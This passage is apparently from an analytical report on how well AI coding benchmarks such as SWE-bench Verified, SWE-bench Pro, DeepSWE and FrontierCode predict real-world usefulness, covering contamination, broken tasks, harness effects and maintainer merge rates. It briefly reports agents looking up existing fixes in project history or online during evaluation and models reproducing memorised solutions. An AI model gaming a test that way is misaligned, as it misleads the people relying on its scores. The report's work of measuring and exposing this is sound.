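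OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in Verified, trying different approaches for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of at least some solutions. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini wrote out a corrected line of code when given only a task's ID. GPT-5 could see the gold patches while asking, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't revealed too much. The results show that all three models had seen some of the material. OpenAI published examples rather than a rate for each model, so the results don't show how much any model's score was inflated.

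Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the projects in Verified without changing what the code does. They reworded the issues, reordered functions within files, rewrote some of the code around the bug, and consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A translation layer turned the agent's commands back into the original names, and the original tests graded the result.

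| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so its scores can't be compared with the others'. Among the other three, DeepSeek stays far ahead, while GPT-5.4-mini drops from just above GPT-5.1 to just below it. The two GPT models' scores are so close that chance could explain the reversal, but familiarity with the projects clearly helps some models more than others.

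Changing the names caused most of the drop in scores. Rewording the issues alone did not affect the scores of two of the three models tested and lowered DeepSeek's by two points. The agents also took more actions on disguised projects, mostly to find their way around the code. In one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to make the same change.

Disguised code might be harder to work on, whether or not a model has seen the original. Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their explanation, but the test was small. If the disguise had reduced the score in the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved about 14 or 15 tasks, and chance variation could easily hide a drop of four or five.

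The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular solution from general familiarity with a well-known project. An agent's familiarity with Django would help a developer working on Django but not one working on a company's private code, for whom the disguised score is probably the better guide.

Other tests have found less evidence of memorisation. Jimenez and colleagues compared performance on tasks from before and after 2023 and saw little difference for most of the early models. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found no tendency among the top ten agents to do better on older pull requests, which have been online for longer. However, a task's age is a weak proxy for whether a model was trained on it, because the tasks in Verified all date from 2023 or earlier and models released since 2025 could easily have been trained on any of them.

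### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other companies to report SWE-bench Pro instead of Verified. When it had prompted models to check for leaks, it had found fewer and milder ones in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch for any of its tasks. By July OpenAI had changed its mind. The best pass rate on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit Pro too.

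Part of that rise probably came from looser limits on the agents. The 23.3% figure matches the score Deng and colleagues reported for GPT-5 at medium effort, when they stopped each attempt after 50 turns or two dollars. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits and 41.8% without them. Lifting the limits added about 16 points, more than a quarter of the 57-point rise, with no change to the model. The whole rise would therefore overstate how much more useful models had become, even if every task had been sound.

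Many of the 731 tasks were broken. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the total. Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

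*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an independent audit of the whole set that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that demanded exact names. This is roughly consistent with OpenAI's result, since OpenAI also counted solvable tasks whose tests check too little.

If 249 tasks are broken, OpenAI's figures imply that the best model passed at least 105 of them. Its score of 80.3% means 587 passes, and only 482 tasks are sound. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in about 69 tasks, which could explain some of these passes. Even if the model passed all 69, it also passed at least 36 tasks with misleading or incomplete instructions or overly strict tests. The lower count from the agent-assisted review gives a minimum of 26. The model may have guessed well from the surrounding code or remembered the solution,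 or the reviewers may have been too severe. These possibilities have very different implications for deployment, and a pass rate can't be used to tell them apart.

The examples fit OpenAI's explanation that people wrote the issues, code and tests for one another. The pylint contributor had just written `get_annotation`, so naturally tested it by name. Fixing three related SymPy bugs in one pull request saved everyone time. The scikit-learn developers wanted a clear warning and checked that users would get it. All of this is good practice on a software project, and it becomes a problem only when somebody uses the tests to grade an outsider who has read the issue but not the rest of the discussion.

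Careful editing has reduced the problem but not removed it. OpenAI discarded more than two thirds of the tasks it reviewed for Verified, but at least 16% of those it kept were flawed. Scale AI wrote out the missing requirements for Pro, but about 30% of the public tasks were still broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models.

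Even with sound tasks, the scores would not have settled which model was better. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, ran every model in one simple harness, Terminus-2. The latest entries on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page use a different simple harness, mini-swe-agent. CAIS also lists the companies' self-reported scores.

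| Source of the score | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS, in Terminus-2 | 50.5% | 56.7% |
| Scale Labs, in mini-swe-agent | 59.1% | 51.9% |
| The companies' own reports | 57.7% | 53.4% |

Claude leads by six points in one harness, and GPT-5.4 leads by seven in the other. Some of this may be due to differences in how well the harnesses stop agents from finding existing fixes. CAIS found agents looking up the fix in the project's history or online, and blocked the routes it knew of. But a developer choosing between the two models would still get opposite rankings from two organisations that both say they tested them on the same public tasks.

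There was another small reversal on the private tasks from startups, which are closer to most commercial programming. Scale Labs reports that Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% on the public tasks to 17.8% on the private ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. GPT-5 solved about eight fewer of the 276 private tasks than Claude Opus 4.1. The order is uncertain with so few tasks, but both models' pass rates dropped on unfamiliar code.

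### How finely a leaderboard can rank agents

Liu and colleagues set aside the quality of the tasks and asked whether the results on the public SWE-bench leaderboards support the rankings. They used the published task-by-task results of 254 submissions, including 134 for Verified, and ran no models themselves.

The top two agents on Verified each solve 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solve the same 285 and all fail the same 51, so their results differ only on the other 164. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading agents, the stronger one typically solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. If the agents' successes were independent, that figure would be about 77% for agents with these scores.

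Liu and colleagues compared pairs of agents using McNemar's test, which ignores tasks that both agents solve or both fail. The test checks whether one agent wins more of the remaining tasks than chance would plausibly explain. Neighbouring agents in the top thirty typically have different results on 61 tasks, split 31 to 30, so their totals differ by one task. One agent would need to win about 39 of the 61 for the difference to be statistically significant, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs came close. Verified would need about 26,000 tasks of the same kind to distinguish a typical pair in the top ten.

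Neighbouring agents may still differ in ability, but the benchmark results are not enough to show it. Agents further apart on the list sometimes differ significantly, and Liu and colleagues sort the top thirty into two or three tiers, depending on how strictly they correct for making many comparisons. Neighbours are easier to distinguish on the full set of 2,294 SWE-bench tasks. The 24 agents with results on it score from 0.2% to 52.6%, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differ significantly.

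This affects prediction much as range restriction does in hiring. Liu and colleagues calculated a standard measure of reliability, which indicates how consistently a test's tasks rank the same agents. It is 0.994 for all 134 agents and 0.475 for the top ten. By the usual formula, a test's expected correlation with any outcome can't exceed the square root of its reliability. Among the top ten, that limit is about 0.69, even if the benchmark measures exactly what matters in deployment.

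The leaderboard entries date from 2023 to 2025, so the analysis doesn't cover models from 2026. It also uses only one run per submission, and an agent's score would vary somewhat between runs, which makes the published order even less certain.

The harness complicates the ranking here as well. Nine harnesses running Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points, while the top thirty span 8.8. The harness's effect on scores is the first of three objections in a position paper by Gorinova and colleagues, who work at Tessl, a company that has built its own system for coordinating coding agents. They also argue that a single pass rate can't identify whether the model, the instructions or the tools caused a failure, and they want benchmarks to test the parts of such systems as well as the whole. Their remaining objection is to grading against one reference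 solution. They propose tests that accept any solution with the required behaviour, and checks on the design of the code.

Liu and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to 20 combinations of models and harnesses. The choice of model accounted for differences of up to 48 points, and the choice of harness for up to 38. A score therefore carries information about the model, but not enough to show which of two models is better when they are only a few points apart. Gorinova and colleagues go too far when they call a model's score on Verified "uninformative" about whether it would solve a given task in another harness. Liu and colleagues also found that the better harness sometimes depended on the model, so developers can't apply a fixed correction for the harness they use.

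The position paper makes one comparison with deployment. It cites a study by Li and colleagues of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, in which projects accepted 35% to 64%, compared with scores above 70% on Verified. This suggests that the benchmark overstates how often agents succeed. However, the two rates aren't directly comparable, because the pull requests involved different tasks and people had chosen which work to give the agents.

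### What the scores did track

These criticisms don't erase the large early gains. The best score on the original SWE-bench was about 2% in 2023, and the record on Verified had reached 80.9% by early 2026. Verified is easier, but even if all 82 flawed tasks were counted as failures, the record would be at least 64.5%. The disguises that Chen and colleagues used lowered scores by 6 to 14 points for the models they tested, and subtracting that as well would still leave most of the improvement. OpenAI says, in the post where it abandoned Verified, that the benchmark provided a strong signal of progress after its release.

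The tasks are also more realistic than those in earlier coding tests. Brand and Denain point out that real users reported these bugs, and that the agent must navigate a large project to fix them. Some critics complain that certain issues give away the solution by suggesting a fix. Brand and Denain reply that good bug reports often do this, and that many projects ask for it.

Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks in Verified. About 87% are bug fixes, and nearly half come from Django. Brand and Denain conclude only that a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can by itself fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects. This claim about the level of success on one kind of work is much easier to defend than a claim about programming in general.

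The early gains came from better harnesses as well as better models. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on its harness. This matters to anyone measuring how fast the models themselves are improving, but hardly matters to a developer who wants to know whether agents have improved, because she uses the model and harness together.

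The audits don't show whether the gains carried over to deployment. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that improvements on Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development. It had shown that the remaining tasks were often flawed and that models remembered some solutions, but it had not compared scores with real-world results. Models may well have improved at real work while their scores on Verified barely moved.

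### Tasks written from scratch

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. SWE-bench Verified had also fallen out of use by that autumn, and none of the three model reports that Berndt and colleagues examined in October included it.

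DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, people wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there was no accepted pull request for a model to memorise. They also wrote a separate grader for each task, which checks what the software does, not how the agent built it. If the grader works as intended, an agent would not fail for giving a helper function a different name. The prompts are shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro, but the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code.

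All the current results come from one harness, mini-swe-agent, with four runs of every task, which makes the models easier to compare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page lists results for 68 systems and describes the benchmark as unsaturated, so it can still separate strong models.

Having only 113 tasks limits how well it can do so. For a model that solves about half of them, the choice of tasks alone creates a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points, compared with about four for the 500 tasks in Verified. Repeated runs don't reduce this margin, because they reuse the same tasks. Comparing two models task by task helps, but small differences will remain hard to detect.

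DeepSWE also lacks the older benchmarks' evidence that someone wanted the work done. Each task in Verified had a user with a problem and a maintainer who thought it worth fixing, while DeepSWE relies on its writers' judgement of what developers might want. It is also unsuitable for some follow-up research. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites benchmark tasks as the sparse requests that users type, found only 19 suitable candidates among the 113 tasks, all requests for new features. The best of the four models it considered solved none of the 19 even with the original descriptions, so the researchers could not have measured any effect of shortening them.

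## Case 3: whether maintainers would merge code that passes

Hidden tests, even sound ones, check only what the code does. A maintainer reviewing a pull request also cares whether other people can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it will cause trouble later. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how often agents' changes pass the tests but fail this kind of review. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, showed agents' changes to maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified.

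The study replaces only the grader. The tasks and written requests still come from the benchmark, so the results don't show how agents handle new requests from users. The study does test whether maintainers would merge code that passes, and any forecast based on pass rates depends on that.

### Blind review of 343 changes

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. Epoch AI had already run five models on those tasks in a single harness. METR took the code changes from those runs, removed leftover debugging files and uploaded the changes to private copies of the projects, each restored to its state at the time of the issue.

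The maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' changes on GitHub, as they would any other pull request. They accepted each one or asked for changes, gave their main reason for a rejection, and estimated the author's progress towards a mergeable change. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change, or which model. This blinding removes knowledge of the author as a source of criterion contamination, although METR concedes that the style of the code may sometimes have given the author away.

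Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the hidden tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests, and used the other 31 to check this. Those 31 covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of them. That is fewer errors than OpenAI's audit of Verified would suggest, and METR did not choose the 31 at random. Correcting for errors at the rate METR observed barely changes the results, but if the tests wrongly failed many more changes, the gap between tests and maintainers is smaller than METR's main figure.

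### The human baseline

Code review is partly a matter of taste, so some rejections reflect the reviewer more than the code. To estimate how many, METR also submitted 47 of the original human changes, picked at random, for review. Maintainers had already merged all 47, but the reviewers accepted about 68% of them.

METR divides every merge rate by this baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, then

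$$\text{adjusted merge rate} = \frac{34\%}{68\%} = 50\%$$

which means that they accept the model's changes half as often as human changes that the project had already merged. The pass rates need no adjustment, because every human change passes the hidden tests.

The merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate after the adjustment, with a standard error of 2.7, and 34.9 points below without it. The two gaps imply an average pass rate of about 58%, a raw merge rate of about 23% and an adjusted merge rate of about 33%. The maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of the changes that passed.

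These maintainers would merge 23% of the agents' first attempts. The adjusted figure of 33% compares the agents with people and is not a merge rate.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that the rejections of human code were noise, and that the same noise affects agents' code in the same proportion. The maintainers' estimates of progress partly support this. On average they judged the human changes to be 90% of the way to a mergeable pull request, so many of the rejected ones must have been close to mergeable. But some may have had real faults, or broken conventions that the project adopted later. The maintainers may also have recognised old patches and approved them for that reason, which would make the baseline too high and the agents look worse than they should. None of these possibilities affects the raw gap.

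The baseline was estimated from only 47 human changes, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were 54% and about 29 points if it were 80%.

The 68% also can't serve as the criterion reliability in the hiring researchers' formula. All 47 changes had once been good enough to merge, so the figure doesn't measure how consistently reviewers tell good work from bad. METR randomly split the scikit-learn changes between the two maintainers, so it can't calculate a correlation between two people's verdicts on the same set.

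The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. A pass on a pytest task was therefore much weaker evidence of mergeable code than a pass on a scikit-learn task. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the larger gap there could come from the project's standards or from that reviewer's.

### Why the maintainers said no

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the issue, even though they passed the tests. Others fixed it but broke something else. Others worked but were rejected for code quality, because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards.

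The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models, which the pass rate doesn't show. Claude Opus 4 passed on 60 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of Opus 4's changes, because much of its progress was from code that failed to code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Opus 4 and improved mainly in code quality.

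An earlier, smaller study by METR (2025) suggests how serious such faults are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from METR's developer productivity trial, drawn from two large projects, and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff, rather than maintainers, reviewed 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as it stood, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The changes that had failed the tests had such faults about as often, so passing the tests was a poor guide to the rest of the work, although four is a tiny sample.

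METR also estimated that repairing the four passing changes would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that people had needed to do the tasks from scratch. If these rough guesses are right, a change that no maintainer would merge can still save a developer most of an hour, before counting review time, even though it counts as a failure in the merge rate. The 2025 tasks were also much bigger than those in the later study, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines against about 17, so the two sets of results don't form a trend.

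### One attempt and no reply

Each agent in the 2026 study submitted one change and got no feedback from the maintainer, whereas the human authors had mostly revised their work in response to reviews before it was merged. METR therefore claims only that someone who reads a 60% pass rate as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without further guidance. It does not claim that agents can't pass review, and it expects that better instructions would fix many of the complaints about quality. It also does not claim to have compared AI with people under equal conditions, or that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

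The study's weaknesses don't weaken that claim much, partly because some of them favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would often be a reason to reject code. OpenAI found that leading models can reproduce some of the gold patches in Verified. Maintainers would presumably accept a remembered human fix, which would also pass the tests, so merge rates on unfamiliar work could be even lower.

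Other weaknesses could have biased the results in either direction. The maintainers worked without continuous integration, which normally runs tests and flags style errors automatically on a new pull request. METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader, but they had to spot formatting errors by eye. They might have missed some, or rejected code for an error that an agent could have fixed in seconds after an automatic warning. Reviewing several similar fixes for the same issue might also have made them harsher or more lenient, but METR looked for this effect and found none.

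The agents all ran in the same harness, where they tended to score lower than the companies reported, and METR guesses that this affected passes and merges about equally. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and several generations had followed it by December 2026. The 24-point gap and the 23% merge rate therefore don't describe the agents that people use now.

### Whether the order and the trend carry over

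METR also converted both measures into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate. The table gives each model's horizon under each grader and the number of tasks on which its change passed and went to review.

| Model | Passing changes, out of 95 tasks | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
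| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model ranks first by the hidden tests and by the maintainers' judgments. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests but ties for last by the judgments of the maintainers, who found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models. These horizons are rough, because most tasks in Verified take similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate. A difference between two and six minutes may be noise. Still, a developer choosing between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by pass rate could easily have picked the one whose code maintainers liked less.

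METR found that the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5), but the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR includes only the models that led the field at release. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate, though that estimate is also noisy. METR calls the evidence for slower improvement weak, and a fit to only five models is unlikely to provide strong evidence.

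*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis on the personal blog Entropic Thoughts, tested whether merge rates had risen at all. It compared three possible trends by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each trend to the other four, and measuring the squared error in predicting the missing one. The average error was 0.0129 for a rising line, 0.0117 for a single step up around the end of 2024, and 0.0100 for a flat line, the best fit of the three. The post concludes that language models had not become better at programming for more than a year.

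The data can't support that conclusion. The flat line misses by about 10 percentage points and the rising line by about 11. The method also puts a rising line at a disadvantage when there are so few models. Leaving out Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, means predicting a mid-2024 result from 2025 models alone. With 95 tasks per model, chance alone typically moves an adjusted merge rate by about six points. With that much noise, a flat line would have the smaller error on average even if the true merge rate had risen by ten points between the oldest model and the newest.

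One reader who commented on a repost of *Are LLMs not getting better?* also pointed out that the sequence mixes Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models with its larger Opus and with GPT-5, and stops just before the releases that many developers experienced as a jump in quality. Entropic Thoughts grants that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models, but replies that people had reported similar jumps throughout 2025. That is a good reason to be wary of developers' impressions, but five noisy merge rates are a poor basis for saying either that progress stopped or how fast it went.

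### FrontierCode puts the maintainer into the grader

Hiring maintainers to review every new model's code is slow and expensive. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, published a benchmark meant to capture maintainers' standards once and apply them automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's findings as one reason for building the benchmark.

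More than 20 developers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, using 36 open-source projects that they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks come from a chain of pull requests and others from free-form requests, so FrontierCode is only partly a benchmark of finished work. The task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's general rules on testing and style and has to infer the rest from the code, as a human contributor would.

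The maintainer who writes a task also writes a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the result. Some criteria are *blockers*, which check for faults that would stop a merge, such as a wrong result or a change to unrelated files. Others, such as readability, affect the score but wouldn't by themselves stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution scores the weighted share of criteria it meets.

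Suppose the invented temperature project became such a task. It might have two blockers, returning `None` for an empty list and leaving unrelated files alone, with a combined weight of 7 out of 10. A helpful comment might have a weight of 2 and a type hint a weight of 1. An agent that meets every criterion except the type hint would score 90%. An agent that writes perfect code but also tidies up an unrelated file would score zero, because it fails a blocker.

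Several of the grading methods address faults that OpenAI found in the older benchmarks. The pylint task, for example, failed agents for naming a helper function differently. To avoid this, a language model can adapt the tests to the names in the agent's code before running them as usual. This accepts more valid solutions, but the model may loosen a test so much that wrong code passes. Another method runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. If they pass there, they can't be testing the fix.

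A language model scores the code quality of each change against a written criterion, and the score has to reach a set threshold. The judges in K-Bench agreed on which work was better but not on how good it was. If judges disagreed in the same way here, some solutions would pass with one judge and fail with another, which would change a model's pass rate more than its rank.

One published task concerns a C++ tool that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to standard error. The user sees the same text, so a behavioural test would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because the code would go wrong if somebody later changed where the helper sends its output. The objection is sensible, and hidden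 tests miss this sort of problem, but a reviewer could explain it in one sentence and an agent could probably fix it in a minute.

### The 81% figure

Cognition advertises an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. A false positive is a wrong solution that the grader accepts. Further down, Lu and colleagues apply the 81% to "misclassification errors" in general and compare with "other leading benchmarks". Their definition of misclassification errors also includes correct solutions that the grader rejects. These are different claims, because a grader could cut one kind of error by 81% and make more of the other.

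Lu and colleagues describe the method only as an analysis of agent trajectories, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. They don't say who decided that a verdict was wrong, or whether that person knew which benchmark it came from. The 81% reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting error rate, since it could mean a drop from 30% to 6% or from 5% to 1%. OpenAI's audit a month later showed that SWE-bench Pro was an easy benchmark to improve on.

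The checks on individual tasks sound thorough. Each author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution unlike the reference to make sure that the rubric accepts it. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to see whether their scores differ accordingly. An experienced developer and a Cognition researcher then review the task. But everyone involved is helping to build the benchmark. METR's method would be a stronger test. Maintainers who had no part in writing the rubric would review the agents' changes without seeing the scores, and researchers would count how often the maintainers agreed with the grader.

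Such a test might find FrontierCode stricter than real maintainers. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the tasks in the new version. Closer review often found unusual cases that the merged code handled badly, including a security hole. It makes sense to fix these problems before using the code for grading, but some of the human changes that maintainers accepted might well score zero as a result.

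### Scores from June to November

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on Diamond, the 50 hardest tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on Main, the 100 hardest tasks, and 51.8% on all 150. Subtraction gives about 87% for the easiest 50, assuming the model ran at the same setting throughout. Its score under the same kind of rubric therefore ranges from 13% to 87% depending on which third of the tasks is counted. Because Diamond has only 50 tasks, the choice of tasks also leaves a margin of up to about nine points around the 13.4%.

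Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reports the level with the best average. The reported score is therefore close to the model's maximum performance, and a developer who leaves the effort on its default setting may get worse results.

Version 1.1 followed within about a month. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a rule that gives a run a score of zero if the agent consulted a source containing the solution. Opus 4.8's score on the Main tasks of version 1.1 was 46.5% in July, up from 34.3% at launch. The model had not changed, so the 12-point increase must have come from changes to the benchmark or to how Cognition ran it.

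Version 2.0 came out in October with harder tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition also added 43% more blockers and put more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that a careful programmer would infer even though the prompt doesn't state them. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

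| Model | Version 1.1 (rank) | Version 2.0 (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% (1st) | 45.5% (1st) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% (2nd) | 42.8% (2nd) |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% (3rd) | 23.9% (6th) |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% (4th) | 28.6% (3rd) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% (5th) | 26.3% (4th) |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% (6th) | 24.3% (5th) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (7th) | 17.7% (8th) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% (8th) | 19.3% (7th) |

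The columns measure different things, so a lower score on version 2.0 doesn't mean that a model got worse. The order within each column is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead both, but SWE-2 drops from third to sixth. The rank correlation between the columns is high, at 0.83, but two versions of one company's benchmark with largely the same grading methods should agree closely. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in the company's comparison (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Comparing that score with the 13.4% from June doesn't show how much agents had improved, because the tasks, the rubrics and the choice of subset had all changed.

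Cognition trains SWE-2 and other models to run in the coding agent it sells, and it publishes the benchmark that ranks them against competitors. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% score on version 1.1 and adds that it is within a point of the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. In *SWE-1.7*, the announcement of an earlier model, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026) write that the principles behind FrontierCode now also guide training. Several of the people who wrote that announcement also worked on the benchmark.

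A company can apply the same principles to training a model and building a benchmark without training on the test, and the scores show no clear advantage for SWE-2 on Cognition's own benchmark. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3. It beats Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1, and by 4.5 to 5.8 points on DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which other organisations built. On FrontierCode 2.0, released after SWE-2, its lead is 6.2 points. Cognition also published the table in which its own model drops three places.

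Outsiders can't check much beyond this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to protect them from training-data contamination. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, leak checks and the hidden requirements that the tests assume. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks. If FrontierCode has similar faults, customers have to rely on Cognition to find and report them.

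### More predictive, or only harder

Adding blockers lowers scores and widens the gaps between models even if the extra criteria have no bearing on real work. If failures are independent, an agent that satisfies any given blocker 95% of the time will satisfy all of them on 60% of tasks with ten blockers and 49% with fourteen. For an agent that satisfies each blocker 97% of the time, the figures are 74% and 65%. The gap between the two agents grows from about 14 points to about 16.5, although neither agent has changed. Cognition presents the clearer separation between models on version 2.0 as an advantage. It does help distinguish models, but the differences are useful to a buyer only if the criteria matter in her work.

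GPT-5 scored about as well as the Anthropic models on hidden tests but did badly with METR's maintainers, largely because of its code quality. A grader that also measured quality would probably have ranked it lower, closer to where the maintainers put it. For a team with standards like those of a large open-source project, FrontierCode should therefore predict the ranking of agents better than tests alone, though Lu and colleagues don't test this against merge decisions on new pull requests.

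Many teams have looser standards than large, mature projects. In its 2025 study, METR cautioned that such projects need unusually strict rules on documentation, formatting and testing, and that agents might do better where those rules don't apply. A scientist who wants a script to clean one spreadsheet doesn't need it to call a logging function such as `LOG_WARNING()`. A benchmark that gives zero to working but inelegant code could predict usefulness to her less well than one that only runs tests.

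The larger problem is that the agent still works alone and gets one try. Cognition describes version 2.0 as its best attempt yet to evaluate user experience, and complains that current agents force people to intervene. But nobody intervenes during the test, so readers can't tell from the score whether a fault would take one comment or an afternoon to fix.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent X clears every blocker on 50 and fixes 40 of the rest after one reviewer comment on each. Agent Y clears every blocker on 60 but can fix only 10 of the rest this way. Y would score higher on FrontierCode, but a developer who reads the code and replies would finish 90 tasks with X and 70 with Y. METR suggests a future study comparing how long agents and people take to produce a finished patch, including review and revision. On that measure, Opus 4.8's mistake with the warnings would add a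 minute or two.

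## Case 4: the same tasks, asked the way users ask

METR changed who graded the agents' work but gave the agents the original issues. *RealSWE*, from August 2026, changes only the request and keeps each task's code, gold patch and hidden tests. Any fall in the pass rate must therefore come from the content or style of the request.

### One bug report, in full and as users type it

*RealSWE* sorts the contents of a bug report into five categories, based on GitHub's standard issue forms. Suppose the user who found the crash in the invented temperature project had filled in the whole form. The last two columns of the table show how often each category appears in bug reports that people typed to coding agents and in the bug-fix tasks of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

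| Category | What the user might write | Typed requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | `average()` crashes with a division-by-zero error when there are no readings. | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behaviour | It should return `None`. | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps | Run `average([])`. | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment | Python 3.13 on Ubuntu. | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | I noticed this after Sunday's power cut. | 26.9% | 47.8% |

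Feature requests have only three categories of information: the requested feature, the motivation for it, and additional information. Nearly all the benchmark's feature requests (96.1%) give a motivation, but few users (8.9%) do. Across both kinds of request, 88% of users state the problem and add at most some additional information. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks contain so little.

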